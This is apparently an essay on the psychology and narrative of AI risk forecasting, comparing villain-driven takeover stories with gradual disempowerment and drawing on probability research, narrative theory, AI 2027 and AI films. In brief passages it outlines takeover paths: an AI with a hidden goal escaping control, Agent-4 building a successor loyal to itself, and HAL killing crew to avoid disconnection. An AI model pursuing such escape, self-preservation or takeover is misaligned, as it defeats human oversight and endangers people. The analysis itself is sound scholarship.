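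A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) made a different objection after a talk by Yudkowsky on the fallacy: "Plausible does not mean probable." This doesn't explain the forecasters' answers, since they chose percentages. But more detail doesn't always have an effect. Researchers found that longer descriptions of AI dangers did not make people more concerned than shorter ones.

### Imagining an event and explaining it

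People may also judge an event more likely after imagining it. *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, 1982) reports that people who imagined events such as being arrested for a crime or winning a contest later thought those events more likely to happen to them than people who had not imagined them did. In another experiment, some homeowners heard about the benefits of cable television while others imagined enjoying them. About 47% of those who imagined the benefits later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only heard about them.

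Trying to imagine an event can also make it seem less likely, if the event is hard to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, told students about an invented illness whose symptoms were either familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, or hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who tried to imagine them thought they were more likely to catch the disease when the symptoms were familiar and less likely when the symptoms were hard to imagine.

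This experiment is direct evidence that concreteness affects how probable an event seems. A reader who can't picture humans gradually losing influence over the economy may take that difficulty as a sign that it won't happen. But neither version of the disease had a villain. If the same thing happens with AI stories, a villain makes a story seem more probable only by making it easier to picture, and a story of slow change should seem just as probable if its scenes are equally clear.

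Explaining how something could happen has a similar effect. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments in which people explained or imagined a possibility and then became more confident that it was true. He argued that people do this task by temporarily assuming the possibility is true and checking how well it fits the evidence. They remain more confident afterward, although they have learned nothing new. Hirt describes the same pattern for future events, including ones that participants knew were hypothetical.

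Koehler's argument applies to experts as well as their readers. A researcher who spends months working out how an AI might seize power has to assume for much of that time that it does. By the end, the researcher may be more confident in a takeover than the arguments justify. The same is true of someone who spends months working out how institutions might decay. The bias therefore favours takeover over decay only if people have spent more time explaining takeover.

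### How much can a story change beliefs?

Psychologists have a separate explanation for why stories persuade, called narrative transportation, which means absorption in a story. It can change a reader's beliefs because following what happens to the characters leaves less attention for objections.

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, developed a questionnaire to measure this absorption. In several of their experiments, participants read a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a young girl to death in a shopping mall. More absorbed readers agreed more with beliefs that the story supported, such as that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. They also found fewer "false notes" when asked to mark anything in the text that rang untrue. Labeling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

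Absorption and belief might be linked because readers who already agree with a story find it more absorbing. To test this, Green and Brock gave some readers instructions meant to reduce their absorption, such as to focus on the wording. These readers' beliefs afterward were less in line with the story, which suggests that absorption itself has some effect on belief.

On average, stories have a modest effect on beliefs. Braddock and Dillard (2016) combined the results of many experiments in *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives on Beliefs, Attitudes, Intentions, and Behaviors*. They found a correlation of 0.17 between reading or watching a story and holding the beliefs it supported. If people were evenly split on a question overall, this would mean that about 58% of those who had read or watched the story agreed with it, compared with about 42% of those who hadn't.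 The correlation was 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, though only a handful of studies measured behaviour.

*The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention* (Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues, 2015) combined studies that compared statistics with stories in health messages. Statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. So the figures above don't mean that stories persuade people better than evidence does. A gripping takeover story might do more to make people act than to convince them that a takeover is likely.

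A story can absorb people without a villain, as novels about an illness or a failing marriage do. Research on transportation would predict that an AI scenario persuades people better when it is told through characters than when it is told as a list of trends. Writers have more often used characters to depict takeover and lists of trends to describe gradual disempowerment.

### Five steps and five routes

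All these effects concern how probable a story feels to a reader. A calculation with invented numbers shows how far that feeling could be from the actual probability.

Suppose that a takeover story has five steps, and that all of them must happen. An AI acquires a hidden goal, escapes its developers' control, gains money and computing power, builds a weapon and uses it successfully. Suppose also that each step has a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is

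0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Now suppose that people could lose control slowly by any of five independent routes, such as the loss of their economic value or the capture of their governments. Each route has a probability of only 0.1, but any one of them would be enough. The probability that none of them happens is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.59. The probability that at least one happens is therefore

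1 − 0.59 = 0.41.

The slow danger is more probable than the takeover, but it probably won't seem so. A reader can accept every step of the takeover story because each is likely, then dismiss every route to the slow danger because each is unlikely. A reader who judged each danger by its typical step or route would think the takeover eight times as likely as the slow danger.

Tversky and Kahneman describe this as a general weakness of estimating probabilities from scenarios. When people rely on scenarios, an outcome that comes about through a chain of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, seems more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing.

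The example doesn't show that a slow loss of control is more probable, because the result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If the takeover story had one step fewer, its probability would rise to 0.41, the same as for the slow danger. The slow danger's probability is also 0.41 only if the five routes are independent. If they all depended on the same thing, such as governments failing to regulate AI, they might all happen together or not at all, and the probability would be closer to 0.1 than to 0.41.

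It isn't clear that takeover is always the chain and slow loss of control always the list. An AI could seize power in many ways besides the five-step story. Gradual disempowerment may need several things to go wrong together, since people who had lost their jobs could still use their votes to protect themselves. Comparing the two dangers fairly requires counting all the routes to each, and all the steps along each route.

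### When naming the routes helps

An author can make a danger with many routes seem more likely by listing them. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. On their theory, a person judges how much support there is for a hypothesis and for its alternative, and the judged probability is

support for the hypothesis ÷ (support for the hypothesis + support for the alternative).

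Tversky and Koehler used the term "unpacking" for describing a general event by listing the particular cases it covers. Unpacking can remind people of cases they had forgotten and draw attention to cases they already had in mind. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader finds 2 units of support for a slow loss of control and 8 for humans staying in charge. The reader then judges the probability of a slow loss of control to be 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. If a list of routes to that outcome raises its support to 4 units, the judged probability rises to 4 ÷ 12, or 33%. A list of ways humans might stay in charge would lower it.

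Experts are prone to this too. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", which averaged 50%. The other half had three more diagnoses on their list, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above".

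In a second experiment, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man who had had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The outcomes covered every possibility, so the average estimates should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%. *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003) reported a similar effect among experienced auditors, who judged a hypothesis more than twice as likely when it was divided into four equivalent ones.

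These results matter for surveys of experts about AI. If a questionnaire named takeover by a misaligned system and grouped everything else under "other AI catastrophe", experts would probably give the slow routes too little probability, even if they had no preference for villains. Naming the slow routes separately and leaving takeover under "other" should have the opposite effect.

Listing examples doesn't always make an event seem more probable. In *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found that typical examples made no difference and atypical ones lowered the judged probability. People thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". Sloman and colleagues proposed that people think of the listed examples instead of the ones that would otherwise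 have come to mind. People who read about pneumonia and cirrhosis may not think of cancer and heart disease. Similarly, an account of gradual disempowerment that dwelt on AI-written songs and chatbot companions might persuade fewer people than one that gave no examples.

The variety of the examples also matters. Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai ran four experiments with 1,115 people in all for *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*. In one question, some participants judged how likely an Italian businessman was to visit "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city" in the next month. Others judged the same event with Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki as the examples. Across the questions, participants gave higher estimates when the examples were varied than when they were similar. This should make gradual disempowerment seem more probable, because its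 usual examples come from areas as different as the labour market, elections and culture.

Listing the routes to an event can make it seem more likely, but attaching a small probability to each route can undo that effect. In an experiment in *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022), everyone read that a person had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. They then rated how likely infection was on an unnumbered sliding scale, and the researchers converted the ratings to scores out of 100. People who read about a single kind of flea gave an average rating of 56. Those who read that seven kinds of flea could pass on the infection gave 61, as support theory predicts. A third group also saw the small probability for each of the seven kinds, such as 8%, along with the 58% total. Their average was 48.

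In another of their experiments, participants read about a medicine that caused headaches in 70% of people through one protein in the body. Some also read that it caused headaches in a further 0.001% through a second protein. This group rated a headache as less likely than the others did, even though the second protein made it slightly more likely.

The five slow routes, each with a probability of 10%, are very similar to the seven fleas. Naming the routes may make the danger seem more likely, but putting 10% beside each may make it seem less likely, even when the total is printed above them.

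### Yudkowsky on the end of the world

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) applied much of this psychology to human extinction. He suggested that if anyone destroys the Earth, it will probably be by mistake, because even selfish companies and reckless scientists need the world to survive if they are to enjoy their profits and careers. He also treated extinction as something that could happen in many ways, including some that nobody has foreseen.

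People tend to underestimate the probability of events that can happen in any of several ways, he wrote, and to overestimate the probability of chains of likely steps. In his example, if seven independent events each have a 90% chance of happening, the chance that all seven happen is about 48%, but people guess higher. If each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 52%, but people guess lower.

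Yudkowsky also worried about how people spend money on safety. He cited a study in which business students due to fly to Bangkok said how much they would pay for insurance against terrorism. They offered the least for the policy that covered the most, with averages of $17.19 for the flight home, $13.90 for the flights in both directions and $7.44 for the whole trip. He made a similar point about governments, citing the security expert Bruce Schneier's complaint that the United States was guarding against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism while neglecting emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

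This warning applies equally to vivid takeover stories. Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that a superintelligence could wipe out humanity, complained that journalists writing about AI cited the *Terminator* films almost as if they were historical precedents. He wrote that a storyteller has to be concrete, while in a forecast "every added detail is an extra burden". Christiano later gave much the same reason for leaving specifics out of his own stories.

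He applied the same standard to reassuring arguments. Someone might argue that a technology is safe because the United Nations will develop it first, prevent it from spreading and keep control until a perfect defence is ready. Every part of that argument has to come true, however thorough it sounds. A detailed account of how institutions will adapt to AI would have the same weakness.

Yudkowsky advises people to give more weight to dangers that could come about in many ways and less to single dramatic plots. Forecasters seldom do this because, as he noted, a list of things that might each go wrong makes "an awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy".

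## Why is it hard to tell a story in which nobody is to blame?

A slow catastrophe could seem as likely as a sudden one if a writer made it just as easy to picture. This is hard because most plots follow people whose aims explain the outcome, and in gradual disempowerment, nobody's aims explain it.

### What a plot needs

The American sociologist Charles Tilly, who studied revolutions and the growth of states, used the term "standard story" for the way people ordinarily recount social life. In his recipe, as reproduced by ArtsJournal, the storyteller takes a few characters, individuals or groups, and treats them as "independent, conscious, and self-motivated". Everything important they do follows from their own decisions or impulses. The characters have motives and resources, and they meet obstacles and opportunities within a limited time and place.

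*Emergent Emergencies in Complex Ecosystems*, an essay on why stories represent complex systems badly, cites several theorists of plot who think that a plot turns a succession of events into a whole with an end point. It also discusses turning points, which people can usually identify only in hindsight.

Gradual disempowerment is hard to tell as a story because no scene can be the turning point. Suppose an insurance company replaces its claims staff with an AI system because a rival has done so and cut its prices. Thousands of other companies do the same. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies, and ministers start to listen to those companies more than to voters. Each decision has a character and a motive, and some would work as short stories. But humanity doesn't lose control in any of them, and no single company could have prevented the outcome by keeping its staff.

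Tilly thought this was a problem with stories in general. In a passage quoted in *Tilly on moving through history* (2016), he called narrative "the friend of communication, the enemy of explanation". He argued that most of what happens in societies is not the intended result of anyone's choices, and that many of the causes are "simultaneous, indirect, incremental, and unnoticed". The post's example is the 1965 civil rights march from Selma, Alabama. A narrative of what the marchers and their leaders decided would leave out the previous fifty years of American politics and economics, without which the march makes little sense.

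Stories also tend to leave out people who merely allow something to happen. According to *systems and stories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, causes in stories work much as blame does. If one person in a story lets another do a job and it goes badly, the person who allowed it didn't cause the failure. By contrast, someone explaining why a rock made a roof collapse would mention where the rock landed. Gradual disempowerment depends on governments that permit automation without ordering it, but a storyteller could easily overlook them.

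If Tilly is right, the difficulty of telling a slow story is poor evidence that it is false, and no evidence that it is true. His complaint also applies to stories of sudden takeover, because a story about one machine's plan leaves out the chip factories, contracts and regulators that put the machine in a position to carry it out. Readers are less likely to notice the omission when they have a character to follow.

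### A swarm without a leader

The literary scholar H. Porter Abbott has studied why people find it hard to tell stories about emergence, in which the parts of a system together produce behaviour that none of them aims at. *Unnarratable knowledge* (Abbott, 2003) refers in its title to evolution by natural selection, and *The Force of Fictions* also describes natural selection as notoriously impossible to represent in narrative.

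The peppered moth is an example of a change that nobody intended. In the nineteenth century, soot darkened the trees near English industrial cities, and birds ate more of the pale moths that rested on them. Over many generations the dark form became common. The proportion of dark moths rose without any moth changing colour or any bird trying to change the species. Yet it is tempting to say that the moths adapted, which makes the change sound like something they did.

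In later work that *Emergent Emergencies* discusses, Abbott described "a massive distribution of cause among agents", none of which has a leading role. There are too many agents for a storyteller to follow individually. The storyteller can describe the overall pattern instead, but the pattern doesn't act. Abbott thought people often deal with this by assuming that something must be in charge, and he called the resulting story "the narrative of centralized control".

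Scientists have made this assumption too. When food runs short, thousands of separate slime mould cells gather into a single organism, and many biologists supposed that a special "pacemaker" cell triggered this. Evelyn Fox Keller, who worked on the problem in the late 1960s, recalled that the idea felt so natural that her original question "simply disappeared". Biologists kept favouring the idea despite good evidence against it.

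This is better evidence for the claim about villains than most of the experiments on blame, because the biologists were deciding what to believe. But it's a single episode, and the pacemaker was a leader with no malice or mind. The episode suggests that people may look for something in control, which could be a government or a market leader as easily as a hostile AI.

Narrative theorists disagree about how serious the problem is. McAllister contrasts Abbott's view, that stories can't represent emergence without distorting it, with the approach of David Herman, who has written about storytelling on the scale of whole species. Michael Crichton's novel *Jurassic Park* (1990) gives some support to both. A mathematician in the novel explains why nobody can fully control a park of living dinosaurs, and *Emergent Emergencies* credits Crichton with conveying real ideas about complexity. Yet Crichton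 starts the disaster with a thief, a programmer who switches off the park's defences so that he can steal embryos.

### Slow violence

Rob Nixon, a scholar of literature and the environment, wrote about a similar difficulty in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011). He used the term "slow violence" for destruction that happens gradually and out of sight, such as the spread of toxic waste or the lasting effects of nuclear tests. He asked how writers could make stories out of disasters that "star nobody".

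Many of the disasters Nixon describes have culprits. A company that dumps poison knows what it is doing, even if the cancers appear twenty years later. But these disasters lack a dramatic moment, so his work suggests that a slow harm is hard to narrate even when somebody is guilty. A writer who added a villain to gradual disempowerment would still have to narrate the years in which little seems to happen.

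Rachel Carson, one of the writers Nixon admired, found a way around this in *Silent Spring* (1962), her book about pesticides. She opened with a fable about an American town where the birds have vanished, the livestock are dying and children fall ill. Carson ruled out witchcraft and enemy action, and wrote that "the people had done it themselves". The fable has no villain, but the book still helped start a movement that led to restrictions on DDT. Carson admitted that no real town had suffered all these misfortunes. She had combined harms from many places, which made them easy to see but also made them look more sudden than they were.

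### Giving the system a name

Another solution is to turn the system into a character. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander did this in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay about situations in which competition makes everyone worse off. He represents the system as Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, whom he took from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.

One of Alexander's examples is a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each farm could earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month. A filter stops one farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. If *k* farms have no filter, the monthly earnings are

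with a filter: 1,000 − 300 − *k* = 700 − *k*

without a filter: 1,000 − *k*.

When everyone uses a filter, each farm earns $700. Then a farmer called Steve switches his off. He saves $300 and loses only $1 through his own pollution, so he now earns $999, while the others earn $699. Every other farmer has the same reason to switch off their filter, and if they all do, each of them earns nothing.

None of the farmers wants this result. Alexander says that "Moloch" does, which gives readers a single name for a pattern that also appears in arms races and competition between companies. He knew the name could mislead. He wrote that nobody believes a demon runs the economy, and that talking as if one did makes it more obvious that the system has no mind.

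By the end of the essay, though, Alexander hopes for an AI powerful enough to kill Moloch and protect human values. Having personified the problem, he looks for a hero to defeat it. A fine of more than $299 a month for running a farm without a filter is a much duller solution, but it would keep the lake clean whoever owned the farms.

Steve is in the story only to make the arithmetic easier to follow, but readers may blame him for ruining the lake because he is the only person with a name. If the other farmers drove him out, the next owner would have the same $299 incentive to switch off the filter. In *The Devil You Know* (2005), the psychologists Deborah Small and George Loewenstein found that people punished an identified wrongdoer more harshly than an equivalent unidentified one, even when they learned nothing useful about the person from the identification. Naming a culprit to make a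 slow disaster easier to picture may therefore lead readers to focus on punishing him instead of changing the incentives.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and destroys civilisation to make room for more strawberry fields. Chiang compared this AI to a more familiar character, the corporation, which he argued already pursues growth without asking whether it's a good idea. He suggested that technology executives who feared such an AI were imagining their own kind of capitalism.

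Comparing the system to a corporation distorts it less than comparing it to a demon, because companies do have targets and the law treats them as persons for some purposes. Chiang also acknowledged that the people who run companies can reflect on what they are doing, though capitalism doesn't reward them for it. But the comparison could easily lead a reader to blame greedy companies, although on the slow account thoughtful companies would automate too.

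### One witness, or a historian from the future

A writer can also follow one person through a slow disaster. Indra Sinha's novel *Animal's People* (2007), which Nixon discusses at length, is set in an invented Indian city based on Bhopal, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in 1984. Almost twenty years after the leak, the factory is derelict, the water is still poisonous and the company has yet to appear in court. The narrator, a young man called Animal, walks on his hands and feet because the poison bent his spine, so readers can see in his body how long the disaster has lasted.

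A story told through one person can mislead readers about the cause. For *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed Americans television news about poverty. Viewers who saw reports on one poor person were more likely to hold poor people responsible for their situation, while those who saw reports on poverty as a general trend were more likely to hold society or the government responsible. Similarly, a story about a claims clerk who loses her job to an AI system could lead readers to wonder why she didn't retrain.

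A narrator who knows the outcome can say which small events mattered. The historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway used such a narrator in *The Collapse of Western Civilization* (2014), in which a Chinese historian in 2393 writes about how climate change destroyed the West three centuries earlier. The historian can identify a failed treaty or a government report as a turning point, although people at the time didn't see it as one.

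Hindsight also makes the outcome look inevitable. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975) gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told how it ended thought that ending had been more likely than people who weren't told did. A historian looking back on a slow AI catastrophe would probably make it seem more likely too, without offering any new reason to expect it. Oreskes and Conway's historian also finds people to blame, including fossil fuel interests and believers in free markets.

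### AI 2027 and the slow version

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025), shows how much a writer can achieve by giving dates to the steps in a story. It is a scenario, written mostly by forecasters, in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people. Alexander, who wrote the Moloch essay, rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The story runs almost month by month from mid-2025 to October 2027, when it splits into two endings. In one, AI systems kill nearly everyone in 2030.

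*Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024) is a short explainer on how people could slowly lose power to AI, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In its scenario, companies put AI in charge because their competitors do. Political parties use AI to find voters, then to write policies and choose candidates. The table compares this scenario with the version of *AI 2027* that ends in takeover.

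| | *AI 2027* | Eisenpress |
|---|---|---|
| **Named actors** | At least eight: the companies OpenBrain and DeepCent, the AI systems Agent-1 to Agent-5, and a later system called Consensus-1 | None |
| **Dates** | Fifteen dated headings up to October 2027, and more up to 2030 | None |
| **Decision points** | At least six | One: whether and how to develop more powerful AI |

Each of the six decisions in *AI 2027* can be traced to someone. China's leaders bring AI research under state control and later order the theft of Agent-2. OpenBrain releases a cheap version of Agent-3. Somebody leaks a memo warning that Agent-4 can't be trusted. A committee votes 6–4 to keep using it anyway. Agent-4 then designs its successor to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. A reader can point to the committee's vote as the moment things went wrong.

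In Eisenpress's explainer, competition "will leave politicians with no choice" and forces companies to adopt AI managers. The lack of decisions is part of the argument, because the danger would be smaller if politicians could easily refuse. But it also removes the moments readers look for in a story. *AI 2027* is many times longer, so it was likely to contain more detail of every kind, but Eisenpress could have found room for one invented company and a specific year.

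Eisenpress names three people: Arnold Schwarzenegger, to dismiss the idea of killer robots, and Hitler and Putin, to show how someone can take power gradually by removing one check after another. Eisenpress warns that AI could do the same. The slow story then has a villain, because an AI with a goal such as increasing sales would seek power to achieve it, and might recruit human allies and threaten people with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

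Kulveit and colleagues describe a different danger. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed their co-author David Duvenaud in August 2025, summed up the paper's claim as a loss of human control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told". Eisenpress wrote a year before that paper appeared, so the explainer can't be a misreading of it. But it shows how easily a writer who sets out to describe a gradual process can end up describing a patient conspirator.

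Duvenaud avoided this in his interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He imagined a future in which people's only income is a regular payment from the state. Many become full-time activists, because persuading the government to give their group more money is the only way left to get ahead. The resources that support them could instead run perhaps millions of simulated beings who seem more sympathetic and morally better than humans, so keeping a "legacy human" alive starts to look irresponsible.

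This slow story has no villain and is easy to picture, but it still has no particular activist, year or vote. A writer could add all three without giving any AI system a hostile aim, which suggests that slow stories are vague partly because of how people have chosen to tell them.

*AI 2027* is also more like the slow account than its ending suggests. OpenBrain and the American government keep going largely because they fear falling behind China, the same kind of pressure that Alexander's fish farmers face. The arms race explains most of the plot, and the hostile AI is needed mainly for the ending.

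Putting dates in a scenario makes it easier to dismiss. If an event doesn't happen on time, critics can say the whole story was wrong, even if the process it describes is continuing more slowly. Readers could easily take the title of AI 2027 as a prediction for that year, though Kokotajlo's median forecast had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out. An undated account avoids this problem, but it gives readers less to check.

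### Heroes, villains and the climate

Experiments on climate stories test more directly whether characters persuade people. In *Cultural Characters and Climate Change* (2014), the political scientist Michael Jones gave some Americans a list of facts about climate change and gave others one of three stories. Each story had its own hero, villain and proposed solution, and was written to suit people with a particular outlook on society.

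The hero mattered most. Readers who liked the hero more were more willing to accept the story's claims about climate change and to support its solution. Jones didn't find a comparable effect for the villain. But he didn't control how much people liked the hero, and those who already agreed with a story may have liked its hero for that reason. All his stories also had villains, so he couldn't compare stories with and without one.

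Even so, the result suggests that slow AI stories may suffer from the lack of a hero, since gradual disempowerment has no villain and usually no hero either. The other ending of *AI 2027* does give readers people to root for, because the committee votes to slow down and researchers build a system they can trust. A slow story could also have a hero, such as an official who tries to keep people in charge of a welfare agency, without anyone in it wanting the disaster.

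Villains may attract attention more than they change beliefs. *Virality* (2025), by the economists Kai Gehring and Matteo Grigoletto, found that American tweets about climate policy spread further when they cast someone as a hero, villain or victim than when they were neutral. In the paper's experiments, reading such a message once could change people's opinions of the characters but not their support for particular policies. People also remembered the characters better, but not the facts. If AI stories work the same way, people would remember Agent-4 but be no better informed about how a takeover might happen.

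### Bad actors and rigged systems

The closest research on AI is *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) by FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that tests ways of explaining social problems. It describes a habit of thought it calls "bad actors, not rigged systems". People tend to see AI as an objective tool for making life easier. When it does harm, they blame whoever was using it and overlook the companies and the market behind it. They then want to control individual wrongdoers and see less need to regulate the industry.

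This supports the idea that people look for someone to blame, but the culprit they find is a human misusing a machine. Looking for a culprit doesn't obviously make them more likely to believe in a machine with its own aims. FrameWorks also found that some people thought of AI as independent of humans and opposed to them, and noted that the same person can hold competing ideas.

To find better explanations, the FrameWorks Institute ran three online experiments with a total of 7,867 American adults. Some read a short message about AI before answering questions, and others answered the same questions without reading anything first. The results came out in 2026, but the experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023, when many people had barely heard of ChatGPT.

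Two of the messages FrameWorks tested described AI as echoing what is already in society. The first traced the harm to society's biases, and the second to the interests of powerful people. Compared with reading nothing, the first raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75%, which was not statistically significant. The second raised it by 6.5%, which was. Mentioning the powerful seems to have helped, although FrameWorks compared each message only with the control group, not with the other message. The powerful people in the second message benefited, but they weren't villains in the sense used here, because the text said the harm was unintentional.

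FrameWorks tested two messages that came closer to blaming someone. One said the rich and powerful had rigged the system to benefit themselves, and the other said something similar about big corporations. The results for these two messages would have been the most useful for judging the claim about villains, but FrameWorks did not publish them.

It had more success with examples of harm that nobody intended. In one, police use AI to decide where to send patrols. The system learns from past arrests, which are more common in Black neighbourhoods because police have patrolled them more heavily. It therefore sends more officers there, and the bias continues even if none of them means any harm. In focus groups, examples like this moved the conversation away from AI as a threat to human existence and towards preventing harm. Gradual disempowerment is harder to explain so briefly because it involves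 many such processes at once, but a writer could start with one.

FrameWorks also told people that AI finds patterns in data and isn't aware or conscious as humans are. Some participants in the interviews and focus groups, who had said that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over, seemed reassured. A takeover apparently became less believable to them once AI seemed less like a mind, as we'd expect if the claim about villains is right. But the focus groups had only 36 people, and the reassurance was mistaken because, as Eisenpress points out, an AI system doesn't need consciousness to pursue a goal or seek power.

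## Do films about hostile machines make takeover more believable or easier to dismiss?

Many people who hear that AI might seize control have already watched it happen in a film. The film may help them picture a real takeover, and people often judge an event more likely when they can picture it easily. But the film may also give them a reason to laugh the idea off.

### From golden servants to Skynet

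Stories about artificial servants are far older than computers. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* begins with the *Iliad*, in which the god Hephaestus forges women out of gold to help him at home. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), whose artificial workers rise up and kill almost everyone. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer HAL kills most of the crew after learning that they may disconnect it. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defence computer imprisons humanity to end war. Skynet, the military AI in *The Terminator* (1984), becomes self-aware and tries to exterminate people. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), a catalogue of real and imagined failures, treats Skynet's story as the model for most shows about AI going wrong.

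HAL is protecting its mission, and Colossus is keeping the peace, as its makers wanted. Neither is cruel, but both are villains in the sense used here because their aims cause the harm.

Other writers have imagined machines taking over without a villain. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country that has destroyed most of its machinery. A scholar there had warned that machines were evolving much faster than living things and that people were becoming their servants, feeding and repairing them all day. No machine had to plan this, because people gained something from each improvement.

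E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909) is even closer to gradual disempowerment. People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation. Each worker understands only one part of the Machine. First the music develops a fault, then the bathwater smells, then the beds fail to appear. By the time the air and light fail, nobody knows how to repair anything. Forster shows that a disaster without a villain can have memorable scenes, although he too needed a sudden collapse to end the story.

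Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) is harder to classify. Its robots exist to keep people from harm, so they forbid anything risky and operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. They bear no malice, and people lose their freedom gradually, one activity at a time. But the robots are still the villain, because their aim explains the outcome. *Classification Schemas* accordingly describes them as having the same goal as Colossus.

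### How much of the fear comes from films?

Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, then at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the hopes and fears about AI in them into four pairs (Baker, 2024, *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI*). People hope to live for ever but fear becoming more machine than human. They hope for a life without work but fear that nobody will need them. They hope for perfect artificial companions but fear losing interest in one another. They hope AI will give them power over others but fear it will turn that power on them.

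Only the fear of an uprising needs a hostile machine. In the other three fears, people accept something they want and lose something else as a result, so Western culture has plenty of AI fears without villains. But Cave and Dihal's pairs of hopes and fears are kinds of story, and one kind could still account for most AI films shown in cinemas.

Most people have seen at least one of these films. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of people had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) quotes a study in which most participants, when asked for their impressions of AI, talked about science fiction films and gave examples such as Skynet and HAL.

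A larger survey found much less sign of this. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's *Scary Robots* (2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 14 mentioned fiction, and only two of those named *The Terminator*. However, 156 mentioned robots, and some of them may have got the idea from films without saying so or remembering the source.

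The same survey asked about the four hopes and four fears. About 44% of respondents had heard that computers might become more powerful than people, the statement representing an uprising, and 30% thought it likely. More had heard that AI might replace the need for humans, and slightly more thought that likely. Neither statement mentioned the machines' goals, so comparing the responses can't isolate the effect of a villain.

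Cave and colleagues found that men were more likely than women to have heard of the uprising, and thought this might be because science fiction writers long aimed their work at teenage boys. People with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard of it, which surprised the researchers because British tabloids often illustrate even harmless AI news with the Terminator. These differences concern whether people had heard of the uprising, and the survey didn't ask which films they had watched.

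Even if a survey included that question, the films' effect would be hard to isolate. People who already worry about AI may choose to watch films about it. And if four in five people have seen at least one, the remaining fifth probably differ from them in age and interests as well.

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, paid online workers to label more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots in the *New York Times* between 1986 and 2016. The share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control was more than three times as high in the final years of that period as in the 1980s. It is unclear whether fiction caused the rise. The keyword "science fiction" was most strongly associated with AI in the early 1990s, well before the fear became common, but Fast and Horvitz also found that AI's role in fiction came up more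 often over time. Even if the two rose together, that wouldn't show that films caused the fear. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

This trend is based on only 231 mentions of lost control in thirty years. Fast and Horvitz also used Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples when they defined the category, so the definition itself included villains. But a 2009 article they quote describes scientists who feared losing control of computer systems that do more and more of society's work, including talking to customers on the phone, which is much closer to gradual disempowerment. The rise in the fear of losing control may therefore include stories both with and without a villain.

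### "That's just *The Terminator*"

*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) describes two opposite effects fiction can have on a fear. It can let readers examine an unfounded fear and dismiss it, or it can get them to consider a seemingly far-fetched fear they would otherwise have ignored. Both could happen to the same person. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* may find a machine war easy to imagine and, for that reason, dismiss it as entertainment.

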